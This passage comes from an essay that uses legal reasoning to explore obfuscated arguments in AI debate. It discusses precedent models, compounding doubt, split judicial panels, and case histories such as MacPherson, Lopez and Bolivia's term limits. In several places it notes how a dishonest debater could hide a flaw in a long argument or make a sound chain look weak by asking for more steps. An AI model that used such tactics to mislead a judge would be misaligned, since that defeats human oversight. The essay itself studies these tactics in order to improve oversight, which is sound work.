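The comparison with the moped could rest on factors, such as having a motor. The other two arguments are harder to check. The rider can reply that the bicycle section shows the council was happy to allow light, slow transport, or that it wrote the ordinance before electric scooters existed. He can also say that the council wanted people to enjoy the park. The adjudicator has no precedent for how much the council's silence about scooters should count, or for whether safety matters more than enjoyment, and so has to weigh both questions.

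Weighing can begin before anyone compares precedents. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the example of a company that shows its drawings to outsiders. Someone has to decide how many outsiders are too many before "disclosed its secrets" counts as a factor. In *Emery v. Marcan*, the court held that showing parts drawings to a few people for a particular purpose did not necessarily destroy their secrecy.

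### The same materials as a chain or as separate supports

The city could arrange precedent, structure and purpose as a conjunctive argument, which fails if any step fails, or as a convergent argument, in which each one adds support for the conclusion.

| Material | In a conjunctive argument | In a convergent argument |
|---|---|---|
| The moped decision | Anything with a motor is a vehicle, so the scooter is a vehicle. | The scooter resembles a moped, which is some reason to ban it. |
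| The bicycle section | Because the scooter is a vehicle, the exception for bicycles cannot cover it. | The council made an exception and left scooters out, which is some reason to ban them. |
| The purpose of the ban | Because no written exception applies, the rider could escape only if the ban had no purpose here. It protects people on foot, so he broke it. | Scooters can hurt people on foot, which is some reason to ban them. |

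Suppose the earlier court called the moped a vehicle because it was fast, not because it had a motor. The conjunctive argument then fails at its first step, which the other two steps depend on. The convergent argument loses one support but may still succeed.

Recursion works well on a conjunctive argument if an opponent knows which step is wrong, but if nobody knows, the argument lends itself to obfuscation. A convergent argument is less vulnerable to one hidden flaw, but it is harder to settle by recursion because, even after one support is refuted, the judge has to decide whether the rest are enough. The supports may also be less independent than they look. If scooters turn out to be too slow to hurt anyone, the city's argument from purpose fails and its comparison with mopeds weakens.

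Real legal rules often mix the two forms. Bench-Capon and Atkinson write the main rules of US trade-secret law like this:

- The plaintiff wins if there was a trade secret AND the defendant misappropriated it.
- There was a trade secret if the information was valuable AND the plaintiff kept it secret.
- The defendant misappropriated it by using improper means, OR by using the information in breach of a confidential relationship.

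The "OR" means the plaintiff needs to prove only one of the alternatives. In *K & G Oil Tool*, the defendant had used restricted materials to help reverse-engineer a product. This was enough to show improper means, so the court did not need to decide whether the defendant had also breached a confidence. In a case about a yacht basin, a trial judge gave three separate grounds for awarding legal fees, each sufficient on its own, so an opponent would have to defeat all three.

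People can also disagree about which form a rule has. In van Woerkom and colleagues' example, worthless information was a trade secret because its owner had guarded it, but it could not be one under Bench-Capon and Atkinson's rules, which require both value and secrecy. Someone therefore has to decide how to read the law before anyone can say whether an error about value defeats the argument.

Dividing a case into issues also lets a lawyer combine parts of different precedents. In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's reconstruction of *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, no earlier case in their set forces the overall result, but *K & G* settles whether the information was valuable, and another case settles whether there was a confidential relationship. They report that a program that divided cases into issues made a prediction in 99.5% of cases, while one that compared whole cases did so in 73.1%. *Using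 Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle every question in a hierarchy of trade-secret issues.

Settling more cases this way makes each result depend on more readings of past decisions. Bench-Capon and Atkinson assume that the information in *K & G* counted as valuable because the product was unique. In a footnote they concede that the opinion in *Mason* suggests a different reason, that the owner had taken security measures. *Mason* comes out the same way on either reading because it had both factors, but the choice of reading might change the result in a later case with a unique product and no security measures.

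### What makes a case hard

Zheng, Grossi and Verheij (2021), in *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions*, define hardness by comparing how well precedents support each side. An argument is conclusive if every precedent that fits the facts supports it, and presumptive if a precedent ranked at least as high as any other that fits does so. It is coherent if at least one precedent supports it, and incoherent if none does. A question is easier when the two sides are further apart on this scale. If the gap is the same, the question with stronger arguments is easier. This gives seven types, from easiest to hardest:

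| Best label for each side | What the precedents look like |
|---|---|
| Conclusive, incoherent | All the precedents that fit support one side. |
| Presumptive, incoherent | A top-ranked precedent supports one side and none supports the other, but some leave the question open. |
| Presumptive, coherent | A top-ranked precedent supports one side and only lower-ranked ones support the other. |
| Coherent, incoherent | Only lower-ranked precedents support one side, and none supports the other. |
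| Presumptive, presumptive | Equally top-ranked precedents support opposite sides. |
| Coherent, coherent | Only lower-ranked precedents support either side. |
| Incoherent, incoherent | No precedent supports either side. |

More precedents do not always make a question easier. Zheng and colleagues apply their scale to New York decisions on whether to govern a lawsuit about an accident by the law of the place where it happened. From 1938 to 1959 all the precedents supported doing so, so the question was of the easiest type. An exception in 1961 put equally ranked decisions on both sides. In 1963 a landmark case favoured a different rule, which made the question easier again, but not as easy as at the start.

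Conflicting precedents can require opposite outcomes in the same case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) points out that the factors alone then leave the answer uncertain, and uses the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts to resolve the conflict.

Zheng and colleagues' scale of hardness does not measure how hard a case is to compute. It treats each argument as a premise and a conclusion and ignores any steps in between, so it cannot show whether a long argument hides its flaw. The hierarchical model includes those steps, but checking them is fairly easy. Once people have agreed on the factors, the links between concepts and the list of precedents, a computer can start at the bottom, settle each concept by comparing the case with every precedent, and move up. Doubling the number of precedents roughly doubles the work, so the task is far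 easier than factoring RSA-2048. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), describes software that applies the theory to several datasets.

Language models have done this kind of checking less reliably than an ordinary program. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, gave models pairs of invented trade-secret cases with four factors each, and used a simple rule-following program to work out the right answers. The models, which included GPT-5 and are now well out of date, all found every difference between the cases. But when the reasoning models had to use the hierarchy to pick out all the differences that mattered, they were right only 11% to 34% of the time. One model wrongly counted a difference as important because it missed another factor that supported the same higher-level issue.

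The rule-following program does not make that kind of mistake, so if two capable advocates cannot find the flaw in a legal argument, it is more likely to be in something people have to decide before the program can run, such as what a court's reason was or how much an ordinance's silence should count.

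## Do small doubts about each legal step add up?

Judges are seldom certain about questions such as why an earlier court ruled as it did or how much weight to give an ordinance's silence. In *The "Language of Law" and "More Probable Than Not"* (1995), Kent Greenawalt, a law professor at Columbia University, noticed that courts handle these doubts differently from doubts about facts. He starts with a criminal trial in which the prosecution must prove ten separate facts, and a juror thinks each is 97% likely. If the facts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.97¹⁰, or 73.74%. That leaves a 26.26% chance that at least one is false (the article misprints this as 23.26%). The juror may have no reasonable doubt about any single fact, but should still have a reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt.

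### The gift of a car

Greenawalt's main example has a factual version and a legal one. In both, Gertrude receives a car for her high school graduation and gives it to a close friend, Rachel. Gertrude's parents sue to get it back.

In the factual version, the law is clear that Rachel may keep the car if Gertrude was over eighteen or if Gertrude's mother agreed to the gift. The evidence on both points conflicts. The court thinks it 60% likely that Gertrude was under eighteen and 60% likely that her mother did not agree. The gift is invalid only if both are true, which is 36% likely (60% × 60%). Greenawalt thinks the parents should therefore lose. He concedes that this is controversial, because judges typically tell juries that a plaintiff need only prove that each point is probable.

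In the legal version, nobody disputes the facts. Gertrude was two months short of eighteen, and her mother kept silent. Rachel argues that a high school graduate so close to eighteen should be able to give away her property, and that a parent's silence should count as agreement. The judge thinks each of these arguments is 60% likely to be wrong. By the same arithmetic, there is a 64% chance that Rachel is right about at least one of them, and either would be enough for her to keep the car. Rachel will still lose, because courts settle each legal issue separately and do not add up their doubts.

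Greenawalt explains that courts try to resolve each legal issue as soundly as possible, and the result of the case follows from those resolutions. The resolutions also matter to people outside the case, especially when an appeal court writes an opinion. Suppose the judge ruled for Rachel because of the 64%. The judge would have to write that the age limit is strict and that silence is not agreement, and then rule for Rachel, who could win only if one of those statements was false. Another seventeen-year-old with a car could not tell from that opinion what she was allowed to do with the car.

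The judge could instead adopt a special rule that being nearly eighteen and having a silent parent are together enough. Greenawalt mentions this possibility as an exception. Porat and Posner (2012), in *Aggregation and Law*, call this normative aggregation and find that courts generally refuse it. In one of their examples, a defendant made misleading remarks that fell just short of fraud, then broke the contract in a way that fell just short of a material breach. A court would typically refuse to cancel the contract, although the two wrongs together might justify cancelling it. A judge who wanted to combine them would be answering a new legal question, and she might have doubts about that too.

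### A mistake the judge cannot identify

Greenawalt observes that a party can win a series of close legal issues even though a reflective judge would think at least one of them was probably decided wrongly. The judge cannot say which one, but knows that correcting it would have changed the result.

This is a lot like an obfuscated argument, but the judge has nothing like Barnes's point about perpetual motion to show independently that the conclusion is wrong. She suspects a mistake only because of her doubts about the two issues, so a better argument on either one could remove the suspicion. The problem can also arise without dishonesty, since the parents' lawyer may sincerely believe both halves of the case.

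The judge also knows that both steps are doubtful, whereas the steps in Barnes and Christiano's arguments looked nearly certain. A longer legal argument would be more like theirs. If the steps are independent and the judge is 90% sure of each, it takes seven steps for a mistake somewhere to become more likely than not. At 97% it takes 23, and at 99% it takes 69.

Recursive debate would treat Rachel much as a court does. Her advocate would have to choose one issue to dispute. On either issue, the judge would find the parents' position 60% likely and rule for them. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule that debaters state their real confidence, the judge would at least see both 60% figures and could multiply them.

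Irvine ran four studies of how people without legal training combine the elements of a claim, and found that very few naturally multiplied the probabilities. A human judge who sees ten steps in a row that each look 97% certain may well be too confident in the conclusion.

### When multiplication gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the separate probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where the last term is the probability of B if A is true. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, apply this to a negligence claim with three elements: breach of duty, causation and damage. If each is 60% likely, multiplying them gives 21.6%. But they argue that most elements of a legal claim are related, so proof of one makes another more likely and the true figure is higher.

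Gertrude's two legal issues could easily be related. A strict age limit may be meant mainly to protect young people from giving things away rashly, which is also a reason to require a parent to agree aloud. Suppose that if the age limit should be strict, there is a 90% chance that silence should not count. The parents' chance of being right on both issues is then 60% × 90%, or 54%, and they deserve to win after all. Two claims that are each 60% likely may have anything from a 20% to a 60% chance of both being true. For Greenawalt's ten facts at 97% each, the chance that all are true may be anything from 70% to 97%.

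Schwartz and Sober think evidence scholars have overstated the problem. They read most jury instructions as saying that a plaintiff who fails on any element must lose, which does not imply that a plaintiff who proves every element separately must win. They also know of no study showing that juries give verdicts to undeserving plaintiffs for this reason. Their argument about jury instructions does not solve the problem for courts deciding legal issues, because a party who wins every necessary legal issue wins the case.

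An adjudicator who multiplies the probabilities of related steps can also greatly overrate an argument. In Barnes and Christiano's logical construction, there is always exactly one false claim among the 1,024, so the chance that all of them are true is zero. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would give 37%.

The arithmetic is different when any one of several arguments would be enough. Porat and Posner consider a plaintiff with two independent claims, each 40% likely to be valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%, but the plaintiff will usually lose. Rachel is in the same position, since either of her 40% arguments would be enough. Her two arguments are the same doubts that weaken the parents' case, which needs every step to hold.

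### Inferences that rest on other inferences

American evidence law has had a dispute about accumulating doubts. Some courts have held that one inference cannot rest on another. In *Cora Pub Inc v. Continental Casualty Co*, an insurer argued that a fire was arson, and the pub objected that the insurer's case was an impermissible pyramid of inferences. The appeals court explained that the rule exists because an uncertain first inference makes the second even less probable, but it added that people often overstate the rule. If courts enforced it consistently, circumstantial evidence could prove almost nothing, because most accepted inferences can be divided into smaller ones.

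John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading American treatise on evidence, denied that there was or could be a rule against basing one inference on another. In one of his examples, the police find that a murder suspect's gun has been fired. The jury infers that the suspect fired it, and then that his bullet killed the victim. Wigmore thought that hardly any trial could go ahead if the law forbade inferences like the second.

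As a compromise, some courts have allowed a second inference only if the first is solid enough. A 1938 Arizona decision required the first to be proved beyond a reasonable doubt, and Wigmore praised it. The legal scholar Peter Tillers, who revised this part of Wigmore's treatise, thought the praise should not be taken too literally. Tillers (2010), in *My 1983 Comments on Circumstantial Evidence and "Inference-on-Inference"*, writes that no single link needs any particular strength, as long as all the evidence, for and against, makes the final conclusion likely enough. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen disagreed and defended requiring the first inference to be practically certain.

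When courts decide legal issues, they may reach the first conclusion with only 60% confidence and then build on it as if it were certain. Neither side proposed doing this for facts. The US Supreme Court raised a constitutional version of the worry about piling up inferences in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it refused to accept a long argument for federal power.

Tillers also warns that multiplying along a chain is usually the wrong calculation, because a small doubt about very strong evidence can destroy most of its value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a suspect is the burglar. The burglar wore an unusual ring, which one innocent person in a thousand also wears. If the court knew that the suspect wore such a ring, the chance of guilt would rise to about 91%. But the court has only a witness, who is right 95% of the time about whether someone wears one. Multiplying 91% by 95% gives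 about 86%. The correct answer is about 16%, because out of every thousand innocent people, the witness would wrongly report a ring on about 50, while only one wears it.

Chains of inference can also rest on conflicting assumptions. One chain of evidence may make sense only if an accident happened at noon, and another only if it happened at midnight. A court cannot add them together, even though each makes the defendant's fault more likely on its own. Lawyers could make the same mistake with a statute by combining an argument from its text that assumes one meaning of a word with an argument from its purpose that assumes another.

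### Three judges and two issues

When several judges decide a case together, settling each issue separately can produce a result that most of them reject, even if none of them has doubts. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
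|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on each issue, they find a contract and a breach, each by two votes to one, so the defendant is liable. If they vote on the outcome instead, the defendant wins by two votes to one.

Two of the three judges think that the argument for liability fails, but no majority agrees on where it fails. Unlike the debaters in an obfuscated argument, each of the two can point to a mistake, but they point to different ones. If this panel judged a recursive debate, the honest debater might have trouble for the same reason, since two judges would rule against the debater on either the contract or the breach.

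There is no obvious way to choose between the voting methods. The philosopher Philip Pettit prefers to follow the group's view of the reasons, partly because he thinks people subject to a decision should be able to contest the principles behind it. Kornhauser and Sager think this goes too far, and point out that nobody would want it for choosing a restaurant. If two of three friends want to eat at the bistro, it doesn't matter that one likes the food and the other likes the short walk. Judges, unlike diners, are trying to reach a correct answer. In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager propose that a court facing the paradox hold a separate vote on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the issues are independent and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons.

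Having several judges may also reduce doubt. Levmore (2001), in *Conjunction and Aggregation*, suggests that agreement among jurors can justify more confidence than any of them reports, and extends the analysis to judges. Suppose three judges hear Gertrude's case, each independently has a 60% chance of being right on each issue, and they start with no reason to favour either answer. If all three agree on an issue, they have about a 77% chance of being right. If all three agree with the parents on both issues, and the issues are independent, the parents' chance of being right rises from 36% to about 60%. But judges who read the same precedents and hear the same lawyers are not independent, and copies of one AI model would be even less independent.

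### A standard of proof for legal claims

Gary Lawson, a law professor now at the University of Florida, thinks courts neglect these doubts because they do not regard law as something that anyone has to prove. His *Linguistics and Legal Epistemology* (1995) describes a judge who refused to hear two linguists on the meaning of a prenuptial agreement because she did not need a linguist to tell her what English meant. The law specifies what counts as evidence of a fact, how much of it a party needs and who loses if there is not enough, but it rarely specifies how much support a legal claim needs. One exception is foreign law, which American courts have long let parties prove with expert witnesses and ordinary standards of proof.

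Lawson's proposal assumes that legal claims are enough like factual ones for a standard of proof to make sense. *The Law-Fact Distinction* (Tillers 2012), a lecture from 1988, defends a similar view. Tillers thinks the strongest objection is that judges sometimes make law, and no evidence can show that a newly made rule is true. He replies that even lawmakers depend on evidence about the conditions they want to change, and that interpreters usually work with settled assumptions about which sources count. This reply does not fully answer the objection. Greenawalt claims only that probabilities describe one aspect of legal judgment, and philosophers still dispute whether every legal question has a right answer.

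In *Legal Indeterminacy* (1996), Lawson distinguishes uncertainty from indeterminacy. Uncertainty is how much doubt remains about a claim after considering all the evidence. A question is indeterminate only if there is too much doubt for any answer to meet the standard of proof. Suppose a court thinks it 70% likely that a man fired a gun. That is enough to establish the fact in a civil case but not in a criminal one, although the uncertainty is the same in both. Lawson writes this relationship as *I* = *f*(*U*, *S*), where *I* is indeterminacy, *U* is uncertainty and *S* is the standard of proof.

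The lowest standard Lawson considers accepts whichever reading is better than each of its rivals. This standard almost always gives an answer, but it may be a poor one. He imagines six possible readings of a clause, one with a 17% chance of being right and the others with about 16.5% each. The best reading then has an 83% chance of being wrong. A court could instead require a reading to be more likely than all the others put together, or to be correct beyond a reasonable doubt. Lawson thinks the reasonable-doubt standard would make virtually every interesting clause of the US Constitution indeterminate.

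For statutes, the Supreme Court seems to have chosen something close to the lowest standard. *Then What?* (Lawson, 2025) discusses *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended courts' practice of accepting a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court held that every statute has a single best meaning, and that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." It did not say how likely the best reading has to be. Enrique Schaerer, a lawyer, wants courts to informally require that a reading of a statute be at least more likely than not. For the Constitution, he proposes the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, because constitutional decisions are harder to change by ordinary democratic means.

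A judge still has to decide the case when no reading meets the standard. Lawson proposes a default rule based on the principle that whoever asserts something must prove it. The US federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, so it should lose if it cannot show that a clause grants the power it is using. A state does not need authorization from the federal Constitution to act, so someone who challenges a state law should lose if they cannot show that the Constitution prohibits it. A person who claims a right against the federal government would also have to prove it, although Lawson thinks most such claims are really disputes about federal power.

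This leaves open whether the standard applies to each legal issue or to the whole argument. If Gertrude's parents have to show that each of their two legal claims is more likely than not, they succeed, because each is 60% likely. If they have to show that the gift was invalid, and the issues are independent, they fail, because both claims together are only 36% likely. Lawson also accepts that the Constitution doesn't specify the standard, so the advocates could end up arguing about that too.

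### The cost of a stricter standard

Applying a standard to the whole argument would catch more hidden mistakes, but it would also reject long arguments that are correct. Suppose 1,000 arguments each have ten independent steps, and each step has a 97% chance of being right. About 737 are sound, and about 263 contain at least one mistake. A court that required more than 50% confidence in the whole argument would accept all 1,000, while a court that required 90% would reject them all, including the 737 sound ones. Neither court can tell the sound arguments from the flawed ones, because they look the same.

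A three-step argument with equally reliable steps has a 91% chance of being sound, so it would pass the stricter test. A ten-step argument could pass only if each step were almost 99% certain. Some true conclusions may have no short proof, and a party that needs such a conclusion would lose under a default rule, however good its lawyers were. But everyone would still know in advance who bears the risk, which courts don't make clear now.

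The number of steps also depends on how finely someone divides the argument. If an advocate splits each of the ten 97% steps into three smaller ones, the judge should be about 99% sure of each smaller step, which keeps confidence in the whole argument at 74%. A judge who gives every step 97% out of habit will end up only 40% confident in the same argument. In a recursive debate, a dishonest debater could therefore make a sound interpretive chain look weak just by asking for more steps.

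## Can lawyers say which step in a line of cases went wrong?

If mistakes in legal arguments can be as hard to find as those in Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments, we should expect capable lawyers to sometimes be sure that a line of cases reached the wrong result without being able to say which step was wrong. We can check this because judges publish their reasons, including why they disagree with each other. Judges and critics have argued about where the law went wrong on manufacturers' liability, the US Congress's power over commerce and presidential term limits in Bolivia.

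### From a mail coach to a Buick

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and left its English coachman lame for life. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to keep the coach safe. The coachman worked for a different contractor and had no agreement with Wright, so the Court of Exchequer held that he could not sue Wright.

Two of the judges objected to where allowing the coachman's claim would lead. Lord Abinger warned of "absurd and outrageous consequences", because any passenger or passer-by hurt by the coach could bring the same claim. Baron Alderson thought that a court that went one step beyond the parties to the contract would have no reason not to go fifty. Neither judge identified a mistake in the coachman's argument, but Baron Rolfe did. He pointed out that it used the word "duty" in two senses. Wright owed the Postmaster-General a duty to keep the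 coach safe, but the coachman needed a duty owed to himself. Cross-examination in a debate could expose this ambiguity, as it did with the two meanings of "the iceberg".

Ten years later New York's highest court made an exception in *Thomas v. Winchester*, which CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law* reprints. A dealer had sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as dandelion extract. It passed through two more sellers before a sick woman took some and nearly died. She had no contract with the dealer, but the court held him liable because his negligence had put human life in imminent danger. The court meant to keep the old rule, and explained that the builder of a badly built wagon would still owe nothing to a stranger who hired it and was hurt.

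The court at first refused to apply the exception to a saw's balance wheel that had lasted five years, or to a steam boiler that the buyer had tested. But in 1882, in *Devlin v. Smith*, it held the builder of a ninety-foot scaffold liable after a painter fell to his death. It later extended the exception to bottles of fizzy water and a coffee urn that had exploded.

Then a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's new Buick crumbled and threw him out of the car. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) wrote that a product is a "thing of danger" if it is reasonably certain to put life and limb in peril when negligently made. A manufacturer who knows that people other than the buyer will use such a product without testing it has to make it carefully. The car fits this definition, and the bad wagon seems to fit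 it too, so the exception left little of the rule.

Edward Levi, a law professor who later became US attorney general, used these cases as a main example in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). In his account, judges compare each new object with earlier ones, and the category changes as they apply it. A coffee urn is a bit like a scaffold and a scaffold is a bit like a poison, though few people would have compared a coffee urn with a poison in 1852. Eventually "inherently dangerous" no longer marked a useful boundary, and the courts abandoned it. Levi thought this was how case law adapts, not a sign that the judges had blundered.

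Willard Bartlett, the chief judge, dissented in *MacPherson* and identified exactly which step he rejected. Cardozo treated the scaffold case as proof that the exception covered things that are dangerous only if badly made. Bartlett replied that the judges of 1882 had considered a ninety-foot scaffold inherently dangerous, since otherwise they would hardly have said that the case fell within *Thomas*. The modern CALI chapter describes the scaffold case the way Bartlett did.

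Bartlett made a separate argument that because the car was going only eight miles an hour, its bad wheel was no more dangerous than the same wheel on a horse-drawn carriage. The courts had long said that a carriage builder owed nothing to strangers. Bartlett therefore thought the court could reach the majority's result only by overruling earlier statements of that rule, and he wanted to leave any change to the legislature.

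Finding the doubtful step in a line of cases may not be enough to win. Cardozo wrote that the earlier cases may have extended the rule, but added, "If so, this court is committed to the extension." A court can come close to making a doubtful reading of a precedent correct by relying on it for thirty years, whereas a false step in a mathematical proof stays false however long mathematicians rely on it.

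New York never reversed *MacPherson*, and many lawyers regard that decision as an improvement. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), Britain's House of Lords also allowed a consumer to sue a manufacturer without a contract between them. Lord Buckmaster dissented, still calling *Winterbottom* "closely applicable". Lord Atkin noted that the court had decided *Winterbottom* on a demurrer, a challenge to the legal basis of a claim or defence before any trial of the facts. Lord Macmillan wrote that American law had "advanced considerably" since *Thomas*.

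If *Winterbottom* was the real mistake, correcting it took 74 years in New York and 90 in Britain. Even then, the old rule survived in places. In 1927 New York's highest court, with Cardozo agreeing, overturned a verdict for a baby hurt by broken glass in a bottle of milk, because her mother, not the baby, had bought the milk. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) describes how the state's middle-level appeal courts both helped and hindered the change he began.

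### From wheat to guns in schools

The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down federal rules on wages and hours in a poultry business because the business affected interstate commerce only indirectly. Over the next seven years it dropped this distinction:

- *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel* (1937) allowed Congress to regulate local activities with a "close and substantial relation" to interstate commerce.
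- *United States v. Darby* (1941) upheld federal labour standards, because Congress may regulate local activities as a means of controlling interstate commerce.
- *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) let the government penalise a farmer, Roscoe Filburn, for growing about twelve acres of wheat too many, although he used part of his crop at home. His wheat hardly affected the market, but the home-grown wheat of all such farmers did.

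The 1937 Court warned that federal power must not reach effects so remote that regulating them would leave nothing local. But it called the question "one of degree", which made it hard to say when a later case had gone too far. Alex Kreit points out in *Why Is Congress Still Regulating Noncommercial Activity?* that for nearly sixty years the Court upheld every federal law challenged on this ground.

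That ended with the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Alfonso Lopez, a student in his last year of high school, had carried a handgun and five bullets into his school in San Antonio. Federal prosecutors charged him under a 1990 law against having guns near schools. To connect that law to commerce, the government argued that:

1. Guns in school zones may lead to violent crime, whose costs insurance spreads across the country.
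2. Violent crime also makes people less willing to travel to places that seem unsafe.
3. Guns disrupt learning, badly educated people are less productive, and lower productivity harms the national economy.

The argument was partly convergent, because any one of these effects might have been enough. The part about schooling was conjunctive, because it needed every link from the gun to the economy to hold. The government took the rule that effects on commerce count from the precedents, and argued that the effects existed.

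Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five of the nine justices, asked what else the argument would allow. He did not try to show that any of the links was factually false. If Congress could regulate whatever affects productivity or learning, it could regulate marriage, divorce and child custody, and write the curriculum for every local school. Rehnquist could hardly think of anything an individual does that Congress could not regulate. But the Constitution lists the powers of Congress, which implies that Congress lacks some powers. The conclusion therefore had to be wrong, wherever the mistake was. Much like Barnes's argument from perpetual motion, this is an independent route to rejecting the conclusion.

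Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with three others, defended the links with evidence. Reports available to Congress suggested that 4% of American high school students carried a gun to school at least occasionally, and that 12% of urban high school students had had guns fired at them. Other studies linked school violence to students dropping out. Scholars attributed nearly a quarter of US economic growth in the early twentieth century to increased schooling. Breyer also thought the Court only had to ask whether Congress could rationally have believed in the connection. This gives Congress the benefit of the doubt without multiplying together the uncertainty of each link. Greenawalt found that courts treat legal issues in much the same way.

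Breyer denied that his argument gave Congress unlimited power. He wrote that guns were an especially acute threat to schools and that education had an unusually close and well-documented link to the economy. Rehnquist replied that Breyer could not identify any activity that the states could regulate but Congress could not. The justices all accepted that federal power had limits, but they disagreed about whether the government's argument would remove them.

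They also disagreed about where the law had gone wrong:

| Justice | Where the mistake was |
|---|---|
| Rehnquist | In the attempt to extend the wheat case from economic activities to gun possession, which is not one |
| Thomas, who joined the majority | In the twentieth-century rule that Congress may regulate anything with a substantial effect on commerce, including the total effect of many small acts |
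| Breyer | In the majority's new distinction, since the wheat case allowed regulation of a local activity "whatever its nature" |
| Souter, who joined Breyer's dissent | In the majority's return to the kind of distinction that the Court had abandoned in 1937 |

Justice Clarence Thomas had a further reason to think that the whole line of cases was wrong. If a substantial effect on commerce were enough to let Congress regulate an activity, the Constitution would not need to give Congress separate powers over bankruptcy, coinage, post offices and patents. Rehnquist was less definite about whether the earlier cases were wrong. He conceded that some of them had "taken long steps down that road" and declined to go further.

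This is fairly close to an obfuscated argument, because five justices rejected the conclusion for what it would imply without agreeing on how far back the mistake was. It differs in that Thomas could name the step he would undo, and four justices did not think the conclusion was wrong.

*Lopez* came 53 years after *Wickard*, and if it was a correction, it was a limited one. In 1996 Congress passed the school gun law again, this time requiring proof that the gun had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce. In 2000 the Court also struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue in federal court. But Rehnquist had given Congress another way to regulate local activities when he noted in *Lopez* that the school gun law was not "an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity".

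Kreit found that most lower courts read this as permission to regulate a local activity as long as Congress included it in a larger scheme. That reading would reward Congress for regulating more. He blamed a misreading of *Wickard*, which in his view had nothing to do with larger schemes. Thomas had pointed out a similar problem in 1995, that Congress might fail to justify a ban on guns near schools but succeed in justifying a ban on all weapons.

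*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) tested the idea on two patients who used home-grown marijuana as medicine, which California allowed. A lower court had relied on *Lopez* to rule for them. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three, with Thomas dissenting. Relying on the wheat case, it reasoned that Congress could rationally think that exempting home-grown marijuana would undercut its control of the whole market. The Court did not overrule *Lopez*, but ten years after refusing in that case to extend Congress's power further, it let Congress regulate local activity in which nothing was bought or sold.

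### Bolivia's term limits

Bolivia's 2009 constitution allows a president one consecutive re-election. President Evo Morales, who had taken office in 2006, won again in 2009 and 2014. In February 2016 voters rejected an amendment that would have let him run again in 2019. A group of legislators then challenged the limit before the country's constitutional tribunal, which set it aside on 28 November 2017. The tribunal's argument was roughly this:

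- The constitution gives citizens a right to stand for office.
- The American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty, also protects this right, and lets the law restrict it only on listed grounds such as age, nationality or a criminal conviction.
- Term limits are not on the list.
- Under the constitution, a human rights treaty takes priority where it gives people broader rights.
- The term limits therefore do not apply.

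Critics could see two signs that something was wrong without examining these steps. The argument used the constitution to cancel one of its own clear limits, and it let Morales run again just after voters had refused to allow it. Nocera writes that the ruling in effect annulled the referendum. A defender could reply that the treaty clause is as much a part of the constitution as the term limit, and that a vote cannot take away a human right. So critics still needed to find a mistake in the steps themselves.

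Lawyers found several errors in the ruling. Inarra Zeballos, who submitted his article in August 2018, thought that the tribunal was right to apply the Convention but had misread it, and that a correct reading would have agreed with the referendum. Cerqueira (2020), in *Is there a Human Right to Indefinitely Run for Reelection?*, objected that the tribunal had used a treaty to change the constitution, which only a constitutional reform should do. The constitutional lawyer Rivera told Los Tiempos that the ruling was void because the tribunal had invented a human right to indefinite re-election.

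Other critics looked further back, to 2013, when the Tribunal Constitucional Plurinacional let Morales run for a third term on the theory that his first did not count because it began under the previous constitution. Aguirre examines the 2013 and 2017 decisions together as disputed interpretations. The tribunal itself said in a later ruling that Morales had used up his re-election in 2009 and that a 2013 law allowing him to run again had unlawfully altered the constitution.

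Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about indefinite re-election on 21 October 2019, the day after Bolivia held an election in which Morales was a candidate. Ferrer Mac-Gregor (2022), one of the court's judges, writes that no international human rights court had ruled on the question before. The court rejected the tribunal's reading of the Convention in *Advisory Opinion OC-28/21* (2021), though the opinion was a general statement of law and did not judge Bolivia in particular.

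The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2021) explained in a summary that indefinite re-election is not a human right in itself, because neither the Convention nor the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man recognises it. This answers Rivera's version of the ruling, but the Bolivian argument did not need such a right, since it relied on the ordinary right to stand for office. MercoPress' *IACH rules presidential reelection not a human right* (2021) reports a second finding, that a ban on indefinite re-election is compatible with the Convention. That cannot be true if the Convention allows only the listed restrictions, so the mistake was in treating the list as complete. The finding did not settle Cerqueira's objection, because a court could read the Convention correctly and still use it to override a constitution.

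Santiago (2021) agreed with the opinion about the rights involved but thought the Court had exceeded its advisory role on another point.

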